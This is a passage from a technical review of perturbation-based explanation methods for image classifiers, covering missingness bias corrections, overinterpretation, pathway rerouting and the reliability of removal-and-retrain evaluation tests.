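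Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did, although retraining was best on the brain scans, with a remaining bias of 0.00067. The comparison somewhat favours MCal, because it used a separate correction for each amount of removal, while each retrained model had to handle all of them. A single correction typically did worse than retraining. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs. The results show that the logits often retain enough information to recover the original prediction, but the network's internal features may still respond to the black patches.

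The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, the class probability fell less after the correction when only the patches ranked highest by LIME or SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) were kept. But the correction is fitted to preserve the original class on incomplete images, so it should improve this score for almost any ranking, including a random one. The correction also reduced the effect of removing the top patches. Sridhar and colleagues present this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the ranking missed the important patches.

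If LIME explains the logits, as in Jain and colleagues' tests, the constants in b of a single correction don't affect the patch scores, and W only mixes the scores for the different classes. For example, if the corrected "tumour" logit is the original one minus half the "healthy" logit, a patch with scores of 0.4 for "tumour" and 0.2 for "healthy" gets a corrected "tumour" score of 0.3. The corrected heatmap is a weighted sum of the original heatmaps, so it can't reveal a region that was missing from all of them.

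MCal needs access to the logits, which some commercial services withhold. It can also overfit when there are many classes. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, W and b contain 1,001,000 numbers. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler version with one weight and one constant per class, which would need 2,000 numbers. However, this kind of correction did worse than the full one in their tests. They also warn that a linear correction may not be enough for some kinds of model.

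*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proposes a related correction, ReCalX, based on the finding that classifiers give unreliable probabilities for the altered inputs that explanation methods use. According to Sridhar and colleagues, ReCalX addresses errors in confidence rather than a drift towards particular classes.

### Classifying a noise-masked image

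Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, build the mask into the classifier. One network looks at the image and produces a mask, and the program replaces the masked parts with random noise that has the same mean and spread as the image's pixel values. A ResNet-18 then classifies both the masked and the complete image. The two networks train together. The training objective rewards correct answers for both versions, similar internal features for the two, smooth masks, and mask values mostly near the extremes. The new model lost little accuracy on four of the five tasks:

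| Task | Ordinary ResNet-18 | New model, complete image | New model, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Lung CT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Brain MRI | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

Formby and colleagues argue that the visible regions must be sufficient for the masked prediction, because the classifier receives nothing else. But the classifier also receives the shape of the mask, which is drawn by a network that has seen the whole image. Since the two networks train together, the masking network could encode the class in the mask's outline, much as a sunglasses-shaped cover reveals that it hides sunglasses. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. The argument also applies only to the masked prediction. When the masks were used to explain predictions on the complete image, they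 did about as well as a simple occlusion heatmap on the insertion curve (57.5 against 57.2 per cent) and slightly better on the deletion curve (16.0 against 18.7 per cent, where lower is better).

Formby and colleagues acknowledge the loss of accuracy and expect the method to work better on distinct objects than on diffuse textures. In the ultrasound scans, the masks were less focused because the black background already met much of the requirement to mask part of the image.

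### Which model the explanation describes

| Remedy | Network's weights | Output for the complete image | Accepts half-blended pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token dropping | unchanged | unchanged | no |
| Layer masking | unchanged | unchanged | no |
| MCal | unchanged | may change | yes |
| Training with masked inputs | changed | may change | yes |
| Noise-masked classifier | new model | may change | yes |

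Only token dropping and layer masking leave both the classifier's weights and its original answer unchanged. But they add a rule for incomplete images that the original classifier did not have, and a different rule could produce a different heatmap. Sridhar and colleagues say that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, although its accuracy on complete images did not fall.

MCal can also hide behaviour that a developer wants to know about. If the snow is covered, the wolf classifier outputs "husky", as it would for a real wolf on grass. The data used to fit the correction includes wolves with the snow covered, so the corrected output moves towards "wolf". This is a better guess about the original photograph, but it hides the mistake the classifier would make on grass.

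None of these papers tests optimised ablation paths. Jain and colleagues optimised single masks with Fong and Vedaldi's method, but only on the uncorrected ResNet-50. Removing the patches that these masks ranked highest changed the model's predictions no faster than removing random patches. Jain and colleagues could not combine the mask search with token dropping, because the search uses gradients and needs mask values between 0 and 1, while a token is either present or absent.

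A search over rankings, like that of Møller and colleagues, would avoid this problem because its masks contain only zeros and ones. The path would need no baseline, but with layer masking it would have to stop before the last patch, or the final average would divide zero by zero. MCal is easier to use with ordinary ablation paths. The mask at t = 0.3 covers 30 per cent of the image, so the program could use the correction for 5/16 of the patches. Switching from one correction to the next would make the probability jump at points where the image hardly changes, and the correction would have to be fitted to blurred blends instead of black patches.

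MCal and training with masked inputs both learn from random masks, whereas a path search selects masks for their effect on the classifier's output. A correction can therefore work for nearly all random masks and still fail for the few that the search finds. Hein and colleagues saw this with noise images, where a gradient search still found images that the classifier labeled with high confidence unless training had included a similar search. Developers could likewise add masks from path searches to the data for retraining or for MCal, then run new searches to see whether the adversarial masks return.

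## Whether the odd responses are artefacts or evidence the classifier uses

Retraining a classifier or correcting its outputs makes sense only if its odd responses to masked images are errors. Suppose a classifier still answers "dog" when almost all of a photograph is blank. Blanking the pixels may have caused this answer, for instance through the outline of the mask or the sharp edges around the remaining pixels. But the remaining pixels may also contain a pattern that people can't see and that the classifier relies on in the complete photograph. The answer would then be evidence of what the classifier uses, and correcting it would hide that evidence.

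### Confident answers from a few pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue that classifiers often do rely on such patterns. They call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing recognisable. In a related case, a skin-cancer classifier relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs of patches that dermatologists already suspected. People can at least recognise a ruler, whereas the patterns in the 2020 paper look like scattered dots.

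The method searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class probability above a threshold when every other pixel is set to the dataset's average colour. For the small CIFAR-10 images, it tests every remaining pixel at each step and removes the one whose loss lowers the probability least. Once all the pixels are removed, it restores them in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold.

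An ImageNet photograph at their resolution has 89,401 pixels, so this procedure would need about 4 billion runs of the network. Their faster version, Batched Gradient SIS (for "sufficient input subsets"), uses the gradient to estimate the effect of masking each pixel. With a baseline of zero, the estimate for pixel i is −xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ, the same differential that guides an ablation-path search. Each round removes the 100 pixels with the highest estimates, so the method needs about 900 gradients per photograph.

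The order of removal is an ablation path with all-or-nothing masks and no smoothing. The program also prioritises pixels whose removal should raise the probability, which makes it as good at finding adversarial masks as at finding real evidence.

On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues tested three networks: ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. When a network was at least 99 per cent confident about the complete image, 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels were enough, on average, to maintain that confidence. They then kept 5 per cent of the pixels in every test image, or about 51. ResNet18 classified 94.8 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent of the complete images and 10.1 per cent of images in which the pixels kept were random. All three networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the complete images. Four people classified only 19.2 per cent of a sample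 of these reduced images correctly.

The high accuracy is less surprising given that the program chose the pixels to preserve the network's own prediction. If the search always succeeds, accuracy on the selected pixels must equal accuracy on the full images. The result does show how easily a search can find such pixels. Overconfidence doesn't explain this ease, because the average subset grew only from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of the image after Carter and colleagues corrected ResNet18's probabilities for overconfidence.

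On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1 per cent of the pixels to reach 90 per cent confidence. For a pizza, most of these pixels lay on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the selected pixels clustered near the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But which pixels are selected also depends on the search method. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the gradient version of the search tended to select pixels near the edges, while the one-at-a-time version selected different ones. Both sets were sufficient, so neither shows which pixels the network used in the complete image.

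Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples because every kept pixel retains its original colour. But replacing up to 95 per cent of the image around those pixels creates edges that were not in the photograph.

### What retraining on the selected pixels shows

Carter and colleagues tested whether the subsets contain real information about the classes by training new networks on only the selected pixels of the training images, then testing them on the selected pixels of new images. They also trained networks on pixels selected using a different architecture. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

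| Training and test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| 5% of pixels, selected by ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5% of pixels, selected by ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 5% of pixels, selected by VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 5% of pixels, selected at random | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The new networks learned patterns from the selected pixels that also held for images they had never seen. So the subsets carry information about the class, and poor calibration alone doesn't explain the original network's confidence in them. Carter and colleagues conclude that the benchmark itself contains these patterns, and that networks learn them instead of how to recognise objects.

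The table also supports a less worrying explanation. The accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, rather than which one learned from them. ResNet20 was even more accurate with 51 pixels selected by ResNet18 (94.9 per cent) than with complete images (92.5 per cent). The selection probably passed on ResNet18's answer, since losing most of each image is unlikely to have made ResNet20 better at recognising objects.

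If a network kept pixels on the left of the image whenever it predicted "cat" and on the right whenever it predicted "dog", another network could learn the prediction from the pixels' positions, even if they all had the same colour. Carter and colleagues based the selection on the predicted class instead of the true one, so that the pixels kept from misclassified images would not reveal the true labels. But the positions could still reveal most true labels, because the predicted class is right more than 92 per cent of the time. Selection might also help by removing distracting pixels, but the comparison with random pixels can't separate the two effects. Training a network on the positions alone, with every kept pixel painted white, would show how well they predict the class.

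The ImageNet results depend less on the selection. An Inception v3 trained on the selected 10 per cent of pixels reached 71.4 per cent accuracy, but one trained on a random 10 per cent still reached 64.5 per cent. The network trained on random pixels was slightly more likely to have the right class among its top five guesses (85.4 against 83.7 per cent). Nearly 9,000 evenly scattered pixels give a coarse version of the whole photograph, so a network can learn from them without any hidden pattern.

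Retraining also can't show that the original network relied on the selected pixels when it classified the complete photograph. The new networks learned from different images and may have learned different features, as Carter and colleagues acknowledge. These networks scored only 21 to 42 per cent on complete CIFAR-10 images.

Other networks did not recognise the patterns unless they had been trained on them. A second ResNet18, identical except for its random starting weights, correctly classified only 25.8 per cent of the first one's 5 per cent subsets. Carter and colleagues suggest that each network has learned its own patterns. But a mask that exploited a quirk of the first network would also fail on the second.

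Carter and colleagues' best evidence that sparse patterns affect ordinary classification comes from complete images. Correctly classified images needed larger subsets of pixels than misclassified ones at every confidence threshold, although one would expect the misclassified images to need more pixels because the networks were less confident about them. Training and testing with a random 20 per cent of pixels missing also increased the size of the subsets. This training raised accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar faults by 5 to 6 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1 to 3 points. Carter and colleagues suspect that the missing pixels disrupt the sparse patterns. However, the training also makes a network less sensitive to missing pixels, so masks would be less likely to mislead it whether or not it had relied on such patterns before.

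### Whether a masked image uses the same channels

Examining the network's internal features is a more direct test. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) describe "pathway rerouting", in which the network gives a masked image the same answer as the original but uses different internal features. To find out whether rerouting raises the area under the insertion curve, they built a method that maximises that area directly.

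Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) searches for five nested masks that keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the image. It adjusts each mask by gradient steps to raise the class logit, with a penalty if the mask keeps more or less of the image than its target percentage. The removed pixels get a new random colour at every step so the search can't adapt to one background. The heatmap is the average of the five masks. EQO is very similar to an ablation-path search for the retaining score, but without the filter that smooths the masks.

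To detect rerouting, Zhang and McMillan identify the channels that support the answer for the original image. A channel is one of the feature maps that a layer produces. In the last block of such layers, they set one channel at a time to zero, always choosing the one that lowers the class probability most, until the probability has halved. They then keep the same channels at zero while they compute the insertion curve again. The measure is

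ρ = (insertion area with those channels at zero) / (ordinary insertion area)

The classifier's response to the masked images depends on the same channels as its response to the original if ρ is low, but not if ρ is near 1.

The quirky four-region classifier shows how this works. Suppose one channel detects region A and another produces the quirk, the "dog" answer when D has mostly faded and C has not. Only the A channel supports the answer for the original image, so setting it to zero leaves only the quirk. Three orders of removal, all with the best possible retaining score, then give different results:

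| Order of removal | Retaining score | Contrastive score | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, B, A, C | 0.875 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| D, B, C, A | 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| B, C, D, A | 0.875 | 1.5 | 0 |

The order that wrongly makes C the most important region has the highest ρ. The order with the best contrastive score still has a fairly high ρ, because the quirk is active for half of the path. If C fades before D, the quirk never occurs and ρ is 0.

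Zhang and McMillan tested their method on 3,000 ImageNet photographs for each network. The table also includes two versions with their remedy, ClipGrad.

| Method | Insertion area, VGG16 | Insertion area, ResNet50 | ρ, VGG16 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.473 | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.408 |
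| EQO | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, strict | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.360 | 0.422 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, relaxed | 0.566 | 0.626 | 0.423 | 0.458 |

EQO had by far the largest insertion areas, but it kept about four fifths of its score when the channels that supported the original answer were set to zero. Setting the same number of random channels to zero hardly changed any method's score. For VGG16, EQO also stayed well above every other method when Zhang and McMillan used earlier layers or different stopping points.

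EQO had the largest deletion area on both networks, which was some warning because a smaller area is better. The contrastive score would still have ranked EQO first. On ResNet50, its score would be 1 + 0.849 − 0.207 = 1.642, compared with 1.424 for Grad-CAM and 1.533 for the relaxed ClipGrad version. Adding the complementary masks to the score therefore isn't always enough to detect rerouting.

Extremal perturbations also come from a mask search, but the search is restricted to smooth masks, and their ρ was no higher than that of methods without a search. This supports the case for smooth masks, but only indirectly for ablation paths, because the test used the pixel ranking from the finished heatmap instead of the smoothly masked images from the search.

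### Creating a class from a black image

Zhang and McMillan also ran the search on an entirely black image, targeting each of the other 999 ImageNet classes in turn. The image contains no object to preserve, but the baseline is the average colour, so the mask can draw a pattern in shades between black and that colour. EQO succeeded for 94.7 per cent of the classes on VGG16, 97.1 per cent on ResNet50 and all of them on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network.

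In this test, the mask must have created the response, because the image contained nothing else. The test doesn't show that the mask also creates the response when the search starts from a photograph of a dog and only has to keep the answer "dog", but the high ρ for ordinary photographs is evidence that it often does.

A third check compares the activations, the outputs of the network's internal units, for masked and complete images. In the last block of VGG16, EQO's images had a cosine similarity of 0.344 to the original activations, compared with 0.561 for RISE. (A value of 1 means the same pattern of activity, and 0 means no resemblance.) But Integrated Gradients had a lower similarity, 0.260, and a ρ of only 0.357. Its insertion area was just 0.098 because its ranking preserved so little of the class score. A large change in the activations can mean that the network no longer recognises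 the object, so it indicates rerouting only when the network still recognises it.

The tests worked less well on the vision transformer DeiT-Small. Zhang and McMillan masked image patches there instead of zeroing channels, and the ratio for EQO (0.453) was slightly lower than for two ordinary attribution methods (0.467 and 0.462). The black-image test still clearly separated EQO (99.5 per cent of classes) from its well-behaved strict ClipGrad version (0.1 per cent).

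### Keeping the search near the original activations

ClipGrad changes the gradients that guide the search and leaves the classifier unchanged. It first records every unit's activation for the complete image. Suppose a unit's activation was 2 for the complete image and is 2.5 for the masked image. The strict version of ClipGrad sets to zero any part of the gradient that would push the activation higher, and keeps any part that would bring it back towards 2. The relaxed version only prevents units that were inactive for the complete image from becoming active.

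Both versions reduced ρ to roughly the level of ordinary attribution methods and kept the success rate on black images at or below 0.4 per cent on every network where Zhang and McMillan tested them. They also had larger insertion areas than any ordinary method in the main ImageNet comparison. The strict version took about 1.6 seconds per photograph on VGG16, compared with 33.5 seconds for extremal perturbations.

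The heatmaps also became much more connected, although ClipGrad doesn't smooth the masks. In a test on 100 photographs with VGG16, the largest connected area contained 2.4 per cent of the top-ranked pixels for EQO and 75.7 per cent for the strict version. The specks in the unrestricted masks therefore seem to come largely from the search pushing the network into unusual internal states. A path search could use the same filter on its gradients, perhaps with less smoothing, but these results don't show how well that would work.

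A low ρ isn't sufficient evidence that a response is genuine. One variant of ClipGrad only prevents activations from falling below their original values. On VGG16 it had a ρ of 0.424, similar to the relaxed version, but it could still create 95.2 per cent of the requested classes from a black image. An artificial pattern can excite the same channels as a real object, and ρ doesn't measure the difference.

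A high ρ is also ambiguous, because the original channels may be as active as before while the masked image activates additional ones that are sufficient on their own. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that zeroing channels may itself create unnatural internal states. They add that every masked image changes the activations to some extent, so their measures can rank methods but can't establish that an attribution is faithful.

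### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

A different approach needs only the classifier's outputs. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, compares two images that differ in one respect, such as a dog in front of two different backgrounds. Both images start from the same blurred picture and appear gradually, along matching paths. At each stage t, the response r(t) is the difference between the class probabilities for the two partial images. The difference between the complete images, d = r(1), determines how to count it:

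- Evidence is a response in the same direction as d.
- Contradiction is a response in the opposite direction.
- Fragility is any response when d itself is negligible, below 0.02 in the main ImageNet-9 test.

The amounts of evidence, contradiction and fragility add up exactly to the total size of the responses. If the background changes the final probability by 0.4, a response of 0.1 along the path counts as evidence and a response of −0.3 counts as contradiction. If the final change is only 0.01, both responses count as fragility.

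ImageNet-9 contains photographs from nine broad classes, with versions that keep the object and replace the background. Lei You tested 72 networks on these images, revealing each pair in two ways. One blended the whole image in from the blurred picture, like a straight ablation path in reverse. The other revealed it patch by patch on an 8 by 8 grid. The complete images were the same both ways.

Revealing patches instead of using the blend increased the total response by nearly 80 per cent. Evidence hardly changed, but contradiction grew by a factor of about 1.8 and fragility by a factor of more than 4. In one place the paper attributes the increase mainly to fragility, and in another to both contradiction and fragility. For example, suppose the blend gives 50 units of evidence, 10 of contradiction and 18 of fragility, or 78 in all. The patches would then give about 50, 18 and 72, or 140 in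 all, and fragility would account for 54 of the 62 additional units.

The choice of path also changed which networks appeared most sensitive to backgrounds, much more so when they were ranked by total response than by evidence. For pairs with a random new background, the rank correlation between the two paths was 0.17 for total response and 0.86 for evidence.

These results suggest that much of the response to partly revealed images has little to do with the complete images. But the patch path also changes the order in which the differences between the two images appear, because it reveals patches according to how much the images differ there. This change in order could affect the size of the response even without artificial edges.

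Fragility does identify a real sensitivity. Among pairs with a negligible final difference, Lei You looked for those in which other background changes, such as noise or a colour shift, strongly affected the classifier. In 88 per cent of random comparisons, a sensitive pair had a higher fragility than an insensitive one. The total response distinguished the two kinds of pair no better than chance.

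However, Lei You states that fragility alone doesn't show whether it comes from off-manifold images, uncertainty near a decision boundary or poor calibration. Redundant evidence can also cause it. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" when either region A or region B is present, and two images differ only in A. Both complete images contain B, so the final difference is zero. But if A appears before B, the classifier recognises the dog earlier in one image than in the other. All of this response counts as fragility, even though the classifier uses A.

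### Telling the two explanations apart

When a classifier answers confidently on a nearly blank image, the response could be an artefact or could reflect evidence the classifier uses. Both explanations are also consistent with such images failing to fool other networks. Retraining on the selected pixels doesn't settle the question either, because it tests what a new network can learn, not what the original classifier uses.

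Changing the complete photograph is more informative. If the pixels in the sky lead a classifier to answer "traffic light", replacing the sky with another natural sky, or with a street, should sometimes change the answer. A changed answer is good evidence that the classifier uses the sky, since the altered photograph has no blank areas. If the answer stays the same, the classifier may not use the sky, or the rest of the photograph may be enough to produce the same answer. The internal tests can then help by showing whether the answer for the masked image depends on the channels that supported the original answer.

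Zhang and McMillan did not apply these tests to the subsets of Carter and colleagues. Doing so would be easy, because the order in which the pixels are removed already defines an insertion curve. There is some reason to expect rerouting, since both methods search for high confidence without smoothing the masks, and the CIFAR-10 networks were more confident about the selected pixels than about complete images. A low ρ would support overinterpretation if the network's answer also changed on natural versions of the photograph. If ρ were high, the subset would reveal little about how the network classified the original.

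Both explanations can also hold for the same image. On the path D, B, C, A, either of two conditions is enough to make the quirky classifier output "dog" from t = 0.125 to t = 0.625. Region A is still intact, as in the original photograph, and the removal of D has triggered the quirk. Setting the A channel to zero in this interval leaves the output unchanged, even though the channel is as active as it was for the complete image. After half of C is removed, the output again depends only on A.

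ρ averages over the whole path, so its value of 0.57 doesn't show this sequence. Computing the ratio separately for each mask would show where on the path the answer stops depending on the original channels and where that dependence starts again. Someone inspecting the path could then give less weight to the images in between and keep the rest of the explanation.

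## Whether removal tests can identify unreliable attributions

Removal tests such as insertion and deletion grade an attribution by how the classifier responds to altered images, but the reliability of those responses is itself in dispute. Optimised paths also have an unfair advantage on the insertion test. Zhang and McMillan used a mask search to show that a high insertion score can depend very little on the channels that supported the original answer. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues cite a similar result for deletion in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Wang and Wang (2024) optimised the deletion score directly and found sequences that changed the prediction as much as possible but revealed little about how the model works.

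### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two causes with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". A classifier that has trained on images with gaps should no longer find the gaps strange. The test has three steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
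2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

The lower the new classifiers' accuracy, the better the attribution, because its top pixels must have held information about the class.

Retraining can recover most of the accuracy that a classifier loses when pixels are removed. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so lost information can account for at most about 13 points of the 76-point fall.

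They also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, so the uninformative features were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until 75 per cent of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

They then tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three sets of photographs, which took 540 altered datasets with five networks trained on each. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the classifier at all. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, didn't beat a random ranking either. Two similar methods, SmoothGrad-Squared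 and VarGrad, did far better. The first squares the gradients before averaging them, and the second takes their variance.

### Why good attributions can fail ROAR

Cai and colleagues trace part of these results to an unrealistic assumption. Accuracy falls sharply only if the test removes everything useful for the task, but an attribution is supposed to cover only what one particular classifier uses. If the original classifier recognises dogs by their heads and ignores their tails, a correct attribution does not include the tails, so they stay in the image. A new classifier can then learn to recognise dogs by their tails, and its high accuracy makes the attribution look wrong.

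Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can keep accuracy high and that the retrained network is not the one being explained. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for an attribution, but if accuracy does not fall, the result is much harder to interpret.

Cai and colleagues also describe a "Sign issue". ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attribution values and keeps those with strongly negative ones, which often lie on the object. Suppose pointed ears raise the logit for "wolf" by 1 and the logit for "husky" by 2. If the two classes were tied before, the probability of "wolf" falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The ears therefore get a negative attribution for "wolf", although they are evidence of a wolf-like animal. ROAR keeps the ears in the image, so a new classifier can learn from them.

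Hooker and colleagues' own results partly support this explanation. When they squared the attributions, so that strongly negative pixels also ranked high, the three basic methods rose from below random to slightly above it. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than that, so the sign can't explain the whole difference.

As a remedy, Cai and colleagues keep the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retrain only the classifier's last layer. This takes a tenth of the training images, runs about 100 times faster than full retraining and changes the classifier much less. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest values of either sign. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, so higher is better:

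| Method | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, SwinT (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1.44 | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 5.24 | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20.03 | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | – | 30.07 | 30.05 |

These scores are weaker support for Integrated Gradients than they look. Cai and colleagues expected it to score best on theoretical grounds and treat that result as a sign that their tests work, so it can't also be independent evidence for the method. The tests also fill the removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses.

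Its collapse on SwinT is more informative because it went against their expectations. They suggest it was caused by a long saturated stretch of the path and by contributions that cancel out. For the function (u − v)², the output is 0 all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both inputs get an attribution of 0. Yet setting only one input back to 0 would raise the output to 1.

### The class in the shape of the mask

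Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new classifier can learn from the positions of the removed pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentioned this possibility. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no pixel values. For one version of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, this classifier reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for complete images. Carter and colleagues' retraining experiment lacked this control. Rong and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that the positions of the pixels Carter and colleagues selected revealed the class, although those pixels came from a different method.

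Rong and colleagues separate the leak from the rest of the score with an identity from information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let I be the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is what the new classifier can learn about the class, which determines its accuracy. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add if the altered image were already known. If every gap has the same colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the information in the mask's shape.

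Leakage through the masks explains why the two removal orders give contradictory results. A leak raises accuracy in both orders, but high accuracy counts against an attribution when the most important pixels are removed first and in its favour when the least important are. The version of Integrated Gradients with the leakiest masks, which used SmoothGrad, ranked last of four methods when the most important pixels were removed first and best when the least important were.

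### A less visible filling

ROAD ("remove and debias"), Rong and colleagues' alternative, hides which pixels were removed. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 180, the pixel gets 4 × 120/6 + 4 × 180/12 = 140. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact averages.

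Rong and colleagues used both fillings to rank eight methods, all variants of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. They compared the rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
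| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new filling, retraining hardly changes the ranking, so ROAD omits it. Grading one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. Testing ablation paths with ROAR would also require computing a path for every ImageNet image it uses. At about 1,000 classifier evaluations per image, that would take about 1.3 billion evaluations before any retraining began.

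However, rankings can agree and still be wrong, because a bias that favours the same methods in every version of the test would also raise these correlations.

### A bias towards blurry heatmaps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found such a bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy was 71.0 per cent after removing scattered pixels and 28.2 per cent after removing a rectangle. With 90 per cent of each image removed, accuracy was 62.0 and 5.3 per cent respectively. Neither method uses the classifier to choose pixels, but the rectangle looks like an excellent attribution under ROAR because removing it lowers accuracy so much. The random ranking that beat Integrated Gradients in the original ROAR study used scattered pixels, so whether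 an attribution does better than random depends partly on how the random pixels are chosen.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps slightly. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the classifier. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. Methods with rougher masks did worse, and roughness alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the amount removed.

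The blurring experiment does not by itself show that ROAR is wrong. Blurring adds no information, but it may make a noisy heatmap more accurate, just as averaging several noisy thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature. The rectangles are stronger evidence against ROAR because they contain no information about the classifier.

Methods that smooth their masks benefit from this bias. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better under ROAR on CIFAR-10 than the paper's own method. Smoothing that method's heatmaps closed the gap. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. So if an ablation path with wide smoothing beat Integrated Gradients under ROAR, the smoothing might explain the result. A fairer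 comparison would smooth both heatmaps equally.

### When the filling or the criterion changes

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how the filling affects rankings for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. One of their options, attention masking, needs no filling because it stops the network from using a patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

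| Ranking | Black | White | Scan's lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the random ranking did about as well as the attribution methods' rankings. The network lost confidence wherever the patches were placed, so the test could hardly distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. With attention masking, all the methods clearly beat the random ranking.

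Poolpol and colleagues also report that the top-ranked method changed depending on what replaced the removed pixels and whether the test used deletion or insertion. But the two leading methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, had overlapping confidence intervals in every test, so these changes may be due to chance. The test set had only 116 scans, and the classifier was right on 57 per cent of them.

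HiResCAM ranked low here, doing worse than Grad-CAM with every filling, although it was the only method that never highlighted the invisible strip in the experiment of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The results don't contradict each other, because the networks differ, but they show that a method can avoid a known error on one network and still score poorly in a removal test on another.

Class-specificity also affects the ranking. Some attention maps show which regions the network attends to, regardless of class. One of these had a deletion area of 0.407, worse than ordinary Grad-CAM but better than Grad-CAM averaged over the three classes (0.475). Comparing class-specific methods with class-independent ones may therefore mostly measure whether the heatmap is for the right class.

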